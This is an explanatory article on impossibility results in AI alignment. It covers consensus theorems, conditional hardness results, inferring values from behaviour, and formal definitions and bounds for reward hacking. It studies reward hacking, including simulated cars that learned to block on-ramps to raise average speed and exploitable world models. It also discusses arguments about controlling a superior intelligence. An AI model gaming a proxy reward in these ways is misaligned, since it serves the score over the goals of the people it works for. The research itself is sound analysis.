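# Impossibility arguments in AI alignment and how AI research assistants should weigh them

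## What does an impossibility result prove?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. Training shifts a policy (a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation) towards whatever scores well on a reward function (a rule that scores situations and actions). Nobody can write down a formula for what people want, so the score has to come from a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A common proxy for chatbots is human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A model can do well on a proxy and badly at the thing the proxy stands for. To prevent this, developers have to specify the target better, inspect what training has produced, or keep the power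 to correct the system afterwards.

Some researchers have concluded that nobody can do one or another of these jobs, at least not completely. Some of their claims are impossibility results in the strict sense, meaning proved theorems that nothing can meet a stated list of requirements under stated assumptions. Others are no-go arguments, which are informal cases for similar conclusions whose premises nobody has fully formalised or proved. Both kinds go by names like "unverifiability" and "uncontrollability", so a claim's name doesn't show whether it has been proved. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty such claims and marks whether each has a proof. It lists Arrow's theorem on voting as proved, but not Goodhart's law, the observation that numerical measures of success become unreliable once people optimise for them, even though experience often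 supports it.

### Agreement among computers

The form of an impossibility result is easiest to see in a theorem from outside AI. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) is about a problem that every distributed database faces, in which several machines have to agree on whether to install a transaction or discard it. In simplified form, each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, the machines exchange messages, and they have to settle on the same value.

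The proof assumes that every message arrives correctly and exactly once, but that delays have no upper limit. The machines have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs. Each machine is deterministic, so its state and the message it receives determine its next step. At most one machine may stop permanently without notice, and the others cannot tell a stopped machine from a slow one.

Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol can meet three requirements at once: no two machines may settle on different values, both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, and some machine must eventually settle in every run. The second requirement excludes the useless protocol that always answers 0. The third is deliberately weak, since a usable protocol would need every working machine to settle. This makes the theorem stronger, because it also rules out any protocol that meets stricter requirements.

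The proof constructs a run that never ends. Call a state of the whole network "open" if both outcomes can still follow from it.

1. Some starting state is open. Suppose instead that every starting state already fixed the outcome. Line the starting states up so that neighbours differ in one machine's initial value. Somewhere in the line a state that leads to 0 sits next to a state that leads to 1. Now let the one machine in which they differ stay silent from the outset. The others see exactly the same thing in both cases, so they settle on the same value in both, which contradicts the supposition.
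2. From any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still land in an open state. If it could not, the outcome would hang on the order in which a single machine took two steps. Let that machine go silent at the critical moment, and the rest have to settle without knowing the order, so that their choice is wrong for one of the two.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever, always delivering the oldest message to the machine that has waited longest. Every message arrives, every machine keeps working, and nobody ever settles.

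No machine fails in that endless run. The possibility of a failure is enough, because the protocol must be able to finish without any given machine.

Databases nevertheless reach agreement routinely without contradicting the theorem, because engineers change its assumptions. For example, they can assume that messages arrive within a known time, so a long silence means a machine has failed. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (The Paper Trail, 2008) recounts that computer scientists already knew how to reach consensus in this synchronous setting. Real networks don't guarantee such a limit, so a time-out will sometimes treat a slow machine as a dead one. A well-designed protocol then loses time but does not let two machines disagree.

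The other change is to let the machines toss coins and require only that they settle with probability 1. A run could still go on forever, but only if the coins kept falling the wrong way, which has probability 0. Weakening a requirement so that a theorem no longer applies is called a relaxation. Fischer and colleagues named both changes in their conclusion and wrote that their results do not show the problem to be insoluble in practice. They also proved that a deterministic protocol works if a majority of the machines are alive and machines can die only before the protocol starts.

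### Validity, applicability and practical weight

Mathematicians, and increasingly proof-checking software, can check whether a proof is valid. The claim that its assumptions describe the real system, called the applicability premise, lies outside the proof, so checking the proof cannot confirm it. Even a valid theorem that applies may still matter little, because it may rule out only something nobody needed.

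For the agreement theorem, the proof is sound, the applicability premise is roughly right for some networks and wrong for others, and the practical consequence is a small risk of delay. It is a mistake to treat working databases as a refutation of the theorem, or to cite the theorem as proof that databases cannot work. Both errors are also common with alignment theorems, where the stakes make people keener on one answer.

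How much an impossibility theorem matters in practice usually depends on a few small words in its statement. Many theorems are worst-case results, which show that at least one hard instance exists but not how often such instances occur. The endless run above is one such instance, since it needs unlucky timing at every step. A claim about typical cases requires a further argument about which cases occur, and that argument is generally harder to make. Worst-case results matter more when an adversary can pick the case, because an adversary who can find a rare failure and trigger it at will can make it common. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety work as a search for guarantees against an ideal adversary.

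Other theorems rule out only perfect performance. In the survey, "unpredictability" means that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough, and that how much predictability would suffice is an open question. For example, an engineer who needs to know that a system will stay off the public internet does not need to predict everything it will do.

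A more serious mistake is to confuse "no method works for every system" with "nobody can show any system to be safe". Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Yet one line is enough to prove that a program that prints one word and stops does halt. Turing's theorem has the form "for every method there is a program on which it fails". It does not follow that there is a program on which every method fails, let alone that every method fails on every program. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do, has the same form.

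### Five kinds of obstacle

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort their collection by mechanism, that is, by what blocks the way.

| Category | What blocks the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No formal system or algorithm settles every question of a certain kind | Turing's halting problem |
| Indistinguishability | Different hidden facts fit all possible observations equally well (non-identifiability) | Telling cause from effect by data alone |
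| Induction | Finite experience leaves many conflicting generalisations open | "No free lunch" theorems: averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | Several desirable properties cannot all hold at once | Arrow's theorem on voting rules |
| Intractability | A method exists but needs more time or memory than anyone has | Imitating some deep neural networks with shallow ones |

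Sorting the obstacles is useful because each kind has a different remedy. More data helps with induction but not with indistinguishability, where the missing information never reaches the observer. Faster computers help with intractability up to a point, but not with deduction. Extra assumptions also help with induction. For example, the no-free-lunch theorems treat every conceivable problem as equally likely, including worlds in which the past has no bearing on the future, and their conclusion no longer holds once the problems have some structure.

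Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude in their survey that some theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. One of their examples is Yampolskiy's own result that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence. The proof concerns what they call explicit control, in which the agent takes every order literally, and it relies on self-referential orders such as "disobey me." They observe that the same proof would rule out explicit control over any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even a person's control over themselves. The result is therefore not specific to AI, and it leaves open forms of control in which the agent uses common sense or works out what the speaker meant.

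They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that proofs of complete safety can never exist because of the limits of deductive systems. Those limits rule out a general method but do not prevent proofs about a particular system. Their better reason is that a proof of safety in the physical world needs axioms about that world, and nobody has the full list. They say guarantees that hold with high probability are still attainable, but do not say how high the probability must be.

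### Proofs that lean on a conjecture

Many theorems in the intractability column are conditional hardness results. Computer scientists can rarely prove outright that a task needs a lot of time, so they prove that it does *if* some widely believed conjecture about computation is true. They do this with a reduction, which turns any fast algorithm for problem B into a fast algorithm for problem A. If A is hard, B must be hard too.

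Until October 2026, many impossibility results relied on two conjectures. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* whole numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps, and researchers conjectured that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to compute the shortest distance between every two points of a network. The standard methods take about $n^3$ steps, and researchers conjectured that no algorithm could bring that exponent below 3. The evidence for these conjectures was weaker than its reputation suggested. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) printed a note that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier. He wrote that he believed the 3SUM conjecture because many people had tried and failed to beat the algorithm, and because he thought it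 was true. He regretted that the conjecture had no supporting theory like the one behind P versus NP, in which one fast algorithm would lead to fast algorithms for a vast class of problems.

Both conjectures are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in time $O(n^{1.9992})$ and APSP in time $O(n^{2.9995})$, for whole numbers of reasonable size. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the underlying algorithm while working on an Anthropic employee's request to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in the proof checker Lean.

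When the conjectures fell, dozens of hardness results that had looked like separate pieces of evidence turned out to depend on the same assumption. Earlier work had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to a third problem, finding triangles in sparse networks, which many researchers considered among the most reliably hard in the field. Claude's method solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem faster than anyone had thought possible, by running a matrix multiplication algorithm from 1982 and skipping the branches that contribute nothing to the answers needed. Because a reduction is also an algorithm, the earlier reductions turned this speed-up into faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems.

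The effect on those results depends on the direction of the reduction. Problems equivalent to 3SUM or APSP, with translations running both ways, got faster algorithms at once. For problems that are only "3SUM-hard", the translation runs one way, so the refutation neither provides a faster algorithm nor rules one out. One such problem is deciding whether some three of *n* points in the plane lie on one line. The best known algorithm still takes about $n^2$ steps, but the reason for thinking it can't be beaten is gone. In AI, Van den Brand, Song and Zhou had shown that their method for updating attention, the operation by which a language model relates parts of its input to each other, was optimal if a related conjecture held. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute that conjecture over part of its range, so part of the optimality claim needs a new hypothesis.

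In practice, hardly anything changed. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the work. Halving the work would take a list of roughly $10^{376}$ numbers. Even these figures are too favorable to the algorithm, because they ignore constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. A new result can suddenly refute the assumption behind a conditional theorem without making the task deemed infeasible any faster in practice.

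Some older theorems about 3SUM never depended on a conjecture, and they still hold. One of them shows that any algorithm that learns about the input only by testing weighted sums of three of its numbers at a time needs on the order of $n^2$ tests. The new algorithm does not work that way, so it does not contradict the theorem. Anyone who read the theorem as a fact about computers in general had added an applicability premise, that it covered every algorithm, and that premise was wrong. An earlier result had hinted at this by showing that testing six numbers at a time reduces the number of tests to about $n \log^2 n$.

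A more serious refutation followed within the month. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be true, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* above zero. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that this is a claim about the worst case. OpenAI refuted ETH, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This also refuted the stronger version of the hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed that version only weeks before among the conjectures their work did not affect, and had given technical reasons for thinking that refuting it might need other methods, which it did.

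Here the gap between theory and practice is very large. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that even the better of the algorithm's two versions only tries every possibility until a formula has $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer's memory could hold. Szeider also compared the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean with the intended theorem, and found it correct for a slightly weaker bound. That comparison is worth making whenever a proof is formally verified, since a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given.

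Refuting a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) stresses this and adds that the new algorithm does not help with other famous hard problems, such as the Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Those problems may be as hard as people believed, though for many of them the proof is now missing.

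The clean remedy would be to prove lower bounds that don't depend on any conjecture. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), this is far beyond current techniques for general models of computation. The paper proves some for a restricted model instead. Other researchers are looking for different conjectures to build on. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes an older hypothesis about satisfiability, from 1990, that is still plausible. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that no algorithm can solve 3SUM with an exponent below 1.5, though an AI might refute this by finding one with a slightly lower exponent.

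## Can one person's values be inferred from behaviour or captured in a reward?

Human values may be non-identifiable, in which case neither more data nor faster algorithms would reveal them. Even for a single person, a developer has to get from something observable to a reward function, either by inferring the reward from the person's behaviour or by training a system on a proxy. Researchers have proved impossibility theorems about both approaches.

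### One behaviour, many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward. Developers often want the reward rather than a copy of someone's behaviour, because a copy cannot outdo the person and may not carry over to new situations.

Most IRL methods assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also err systematically. They put things off, fear losses more than they value gains, and forget. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming how rational the person is. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's good sense and biases.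 The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to recover both $R$ and $p$ from it.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

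Suppose Ana can have tea or coffee, and always takes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour at all, including hers:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** Ana values tea at 0 and coffee at 0. She takes tea whatever she values.
- **Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did.** Tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and she takes the option with the higher immediate reward.
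- **Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated.** Tea is worth −1 and coffee 0, and she takes the option with the lower immediate reward.

The greedy explanation implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. If Ana spilled her tea, it would imply that she wanted to spill it, even though the explanation looks like common sense in this tiny example. The anti-greedy explanation fits the same facts, but an assistant that accepted it would bring her coffee.

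How badly could such an assistant do? The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best available policy, as measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem. Whatever policy $\pi$ the assistant follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

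Whatever policy the assistant follows, under some possible reward its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. This is because the assistant's regret under a reward plus its regret under the negation of that reward equals the gap between the best and worst policies, so one of the two regrets must be at least half the gap. If Ana's rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always orders tea risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin risks 1, which matches the bound. This is a worst-case result about an assistant that has ruled out no possible rewards, and such an assistant can do no better than toss the coin.

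### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple hypotheses does not help the learner here, although it usually overcomes "no free lunch" results of this sort. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object's description. Their argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit the behaviour can recover the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself.
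2. Each degenerate explanation takes only a few more lines than the policy. The greedy one, for example, needs the rule "return 1 if the policy would do this, and 0 otherwise".
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore within a small constant of the shortest explanation that fits.

A similar argument applies to the true explanation and the version that negates both Ana's planner and her reward. Both produce the same behaviour, and their descriptions are almost the same length.

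The weak point is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which Ana's true planner and reward have the one-character name "0" and every rival pair takes pages to write. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. In these, a short list of basic operations (applying a planner to a reward, negating both, wrapping a policy up as a reward) adds at most $c$ bits, for some $c$ that they "feel is intuitively low enough". They prove the three steps given such a language. Nobody has a formal test for which languages are reasonable, so they call the results semi-formal.

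They also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a full account of a person would have to specify the exact size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple recipe.

The argument depends on the conjecture more than it may seem to. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a gap of twenty bits, less than three typed characters, changes the probability by a factor of about a million. Explanations "within a small constant" of each other in complexity can therefore differ greatly in probability. A preference for simplicity might favour Ana's true reward over its negation by a wide margin, or the reverse, and the definition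 of a reasonable language doesn't determine which. Simplicity counts heavily against the truth and in favour of the greedy and indifferent accounts only if the conjecture holds.

Papers that cite the result tend to omit these conditions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say it shows that, given a bias towards simplicity, a reward and a behavioural model cannot be learned jointly from one data set. They don't mention the condition on the language or the conjecture.

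### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot deduce these from observation alone. They do not conclude that machines cannot learn what people value. The theorem applies to people too, yet people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions of this kind, beyond a preference for simplicity.

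If Ana says that she likes tea, an observer who allows for every possible planner still learns nothing about her preferences. Speaking is one more thing she does, and whatever she likes, some planner would make her say it. The observer can learn a great deal from her words by making the modest assumption that people mostly mean what they say, but no amount of data could replace that assumption.

RLHF already relies on an assumption like this. Its standard model of raters, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. This model assumes from the start that no rater reliably chooses the worse answer, which excludes the anti-greedy planner.

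Shared human judgements could supply more. Novels, court records and gossip contain many judgements about what somebody wanted and where they went wrong, and a system trained on text can learn to reproduce them. Trusting these judgements is still a normative assumption, but a short one, which gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. If "believe what people generally say about each other" yields a reasonable explanation of a person, then that explanation may not be much longer than a full description of human behaviour, which includes everything people say.

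Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate part of this objection. They point out that American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about which choice is rational in well-known gambling puzzles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions affects what people report about their own values. This evidence is good reason to doubt that there is a single correct interpretation of a person, but weaker reason to doubt that there is a usable one. People can see that Ana spilled her tea by accident without a theory of rationality. But they disagree about whether a man who keeps gambling away his wages is getting what he wants, so a developer can't settle that case by relying on common opinion.

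Another possible source is evidence about how the person thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls. Perhaps she works out the odds from the cards, expects to win and wants the money. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, judges from his confidence that he must have the better hand, and calls so that he can win big. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could see her reasoning could tell them apart. The theorem does not cover this, because it assumes that the observer has only the policy. The observer would still have to know what the parts of Alice's reasoning stand for, and researchers who try to explain neural networks face the same difficulty.

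### How wrong can the model of a person be?

Suppose a developer accepts the need for assumptions and picks a planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person takes better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much better they are. Skalse and Abate note that when this model is exactly correct, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The reward is only partially identifiable, because the observer cannot determine every number in it, but the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is better.

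No model of a person is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate proved that small errors can matter a lot. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. If the observer is slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the environment responds to actions, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within less than 0.5 of the person's true reward. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated. An error in the assumed amount of randomness in the person's choices does no harm.

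A numerical example illustrates the discounting result. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, but an observer assumes the factor is 0.91. Suppose also that the person gets a reward of 91 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. The two cancel at 0.91, so the observer cannot tell whether the person's values include them, but at the person's actual factor of 0.9 the pair is worth 1. Multiplying both amounts by a million makes the pair worth a million to the person, enough to outweigh everything else they care about, yet the amounts still cancel under the observer's assumption.

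That example also shows how extreme the bad cases can be. The theorem establishes that the observer's inference fails for some reward function, but rewards with enormous sums that almost cancel are unlikely to describe anyone. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of candidate rewards, but warn that the set must still contain the true one.

They also proved that, for any behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The simplest example is Ana, who hardly cares whether she drinks tea or coffee. If she chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time, she slightly prefers tea, and if she chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time, she slightly prefers coffee. Her behaviour is almost the same in both cases, but the rankings are opposite. The error measure ignores the strength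 of preferences, so it counts confusing the two as the largest possible error, even though Ana would lose almost nothing from the mistake. However, someone with strong preferences who chose very erratically would behave in the same way and would lose a lot.

A more ordinary problem is how people discount future rewards. Standard IRL gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ fixed, but experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with weight $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$, and enjoying the benefits afterwards $30$. With $k=1$, the full plan looks worthwhile at first because its value is $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$. Once the person has paid and is at the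 gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$ and going home is worth 0, so they buy the membership and then go home without exercising.

For people who discount in this way, Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour does not contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the observer knows the form of the discounting. Someone must also first define what "best" means for a person whose preferences reverse. The person's behaviour shows a conflict between the preference that led them to buy the membership and the wish to go home, but somebody has to decide which one the assistant should serve.

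### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A developer who gives up on recovering the true reward can use a proxy instead, but this risks reward hacking, in which a system collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In one, the scoring is flawed, so behaviour within the rules earns points without serving the goal. In the other, the environment has glitches and gaps that let the system bypass the task.

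Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

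A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may ignore distinctions that the true reward makes.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen.

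Theorem 1 concerns sets of policies that contain an "open" set, which roughly means that they include some policy together with every small variation on it. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and scores every policy the same. No proxy can therefore be both simpler than the true reward and perfectly safe. For example, if the cleaning robot can clean rooms with any probability, the previously safe proxy for attic and bedroom is no longer safe. A half chance of cleaning the attic scores 0.5 on the proxy and certainly cleaning the kitchen scores 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

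The general proof is geometric. It represents each policy by its visit counts, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value of a policy is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Any open set of policies contains two that differ by such a change. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, does not avoid this conflict, because both sets contain open sets.

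Theorem 2 gives the opposite answer for finite sets of policies. For any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The construction gradually changes the true reward into its opposite and stops as soon as two policies tie, before any ranking has reversed. Starting from the true reward limits the result's usefulness, because the designer doesn't have it.

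As first published, Theorem 2 was slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The smallest counterexample has two policies. Any second reward either ranks them in the same order as the first, reverses the order, or scores them equally and is therefore trivial, so the proxy described in the theorem does not exist. The same happens with more policies on a line, because every difference in value is then a multiple of a single number, so making one pair tie makes them all tie. When the counts do not all lie on a line, the original proof works, because the gradual turn can always avoid the trivial rewards.

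The 2026 paper calls the omission a "minor oversight", which seems right, since the condition excludes only degenerate sets and the impossibility claim rests on Theorem 1, which never depended on it. The paper also proves Theorem 1 again by a different method. A reviewer in 2022 could rightly have said that Theorem 2 was false as stated and that the error hardly mattered to the impossibility claim.

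### What "hackable" leaves open

Theorem 1 shows only that there are two policies which the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. It does not show that training on the proxy will go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The two policies may differ only slightly, and training may never come near either of them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do very well on the true reward but badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet the possibility would be enough to make its reward hackable.

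Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict the path that training takes. The proxy and the true reward can rise together for a long time before the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. This is direct evidence of danger, but hacking did not occur in the other four settings, even though Theorem 1 would typically count those proxies as hackable too. Skalse and colleagues also say that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The second half of that claim goes beyond the theorem, which implies only that the definition cannot certify the optimisation as safe. Their more moderate practical advice is to use such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validate it before deployment.

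*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis from flawed rewards to flawed simulations, where the problem resembles the glitches in the second kind of reward hacking. A world model is a system's learned picture of how its environment responds to actions. It is exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. On policy sets that contain an open set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. Here, restricting the policies to a finite set does not always avoid the problem, because on some finite sets every world model gives the same ranking and no interesting safe alternative exists.

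This paper supplies its own relaxation. It ignores disagreements unless both the model and reality favour their preferred policy by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most $\delta$, then no such disagreement can occur as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

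With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.01 per cent extends it to 101 steps. The impossibility therefore depends on accuracy, tolerance and how far ahead the system plans, rather than holding unconditionally.

### Proxies that only have to be good enough

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) relax the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. In traffic, for instance, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. So they start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a proxy $r$-correlated if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking means that a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true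 reward than the base policy. In their simulation, self-driving cars trained for average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing but stopped the cars on the ramps from reaching their destinations.

Blocked ramps are outside the range of normal driving, and there the correlation no longer holds. This suggests penalising a policy for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

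$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the spread of the reward under that policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often visits situations that the base policy rarely visited. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved, even though nobody has measured it.

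The theorem requires that the new policy never do anything that the base policy never does. The designer must also supply a value for $r$, which means making an assumption about a reward nobody can see. The right-hand side may be negative for every policy worth having, in which case the safe course is to keep the base policy. The experiments give an idea of how much reward this sacrifices. The table shows true reward, where higher is better, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

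| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

Training on the proxy alone was much worse than doing nothing in every case. Adding the penalty prevented this. It achieved about five-sixths of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about a sixth in the pandemic task. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer without access to the true reward could not tell which strength was best. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward was itself a larger learned model, which the researchers found could be hacked with enough optimisation.

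Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a negative result about RLHF as usually practised, which penalises changes in the probability of each action rather than changes in visit counts. In general, almost no penalty of this type can give a lower bound on the true gain, because small changes in each action can add up. In the insulin task, slightly lower doses led over time to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ for systems that act over many steps, as language models increasingly do.

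Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. They train a policy against the worst of all the reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same standardised units, their lower bound on the true gain is

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. If the policy has moved a little, with $\chi^2 = 1.25$, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of 0.41 and the new one 0.5. If it has moved further, with $\chi^2 = 5$, the bounds are −0.43 and −0.4, and neither excludes reward hacking. In experiments the policies of Liu and colleagues had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. Where the base policy never goes, though, the correlation says nothing about the true reward, and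 the worst case there is unlimited.

Both methods leave the proxy as it is and limit how hard the system optimises it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the proxy instead. Their method repeatedly trains a policy on the current proxy, asks people to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and adds a correction to the reward, mainly where the proxy scored bad behaviour too highly. The reference policy need not be good, since it serves only as a contrast. They proved that a variant's total regret matches that of earlier preference-based methods, up to constant factors, in problems with finitely many states where the true return is a weighted sum of known features. On benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

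This brings back the problem of inference, because a system can infer values from comparisons only by assuming a link between what people choose and what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model for that link, and they also used it to generate the comparisons in their experiments. This guaranteed that the assumption held, but there would be no such guarantee with human raters.

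## Can one objective represent many people's values?

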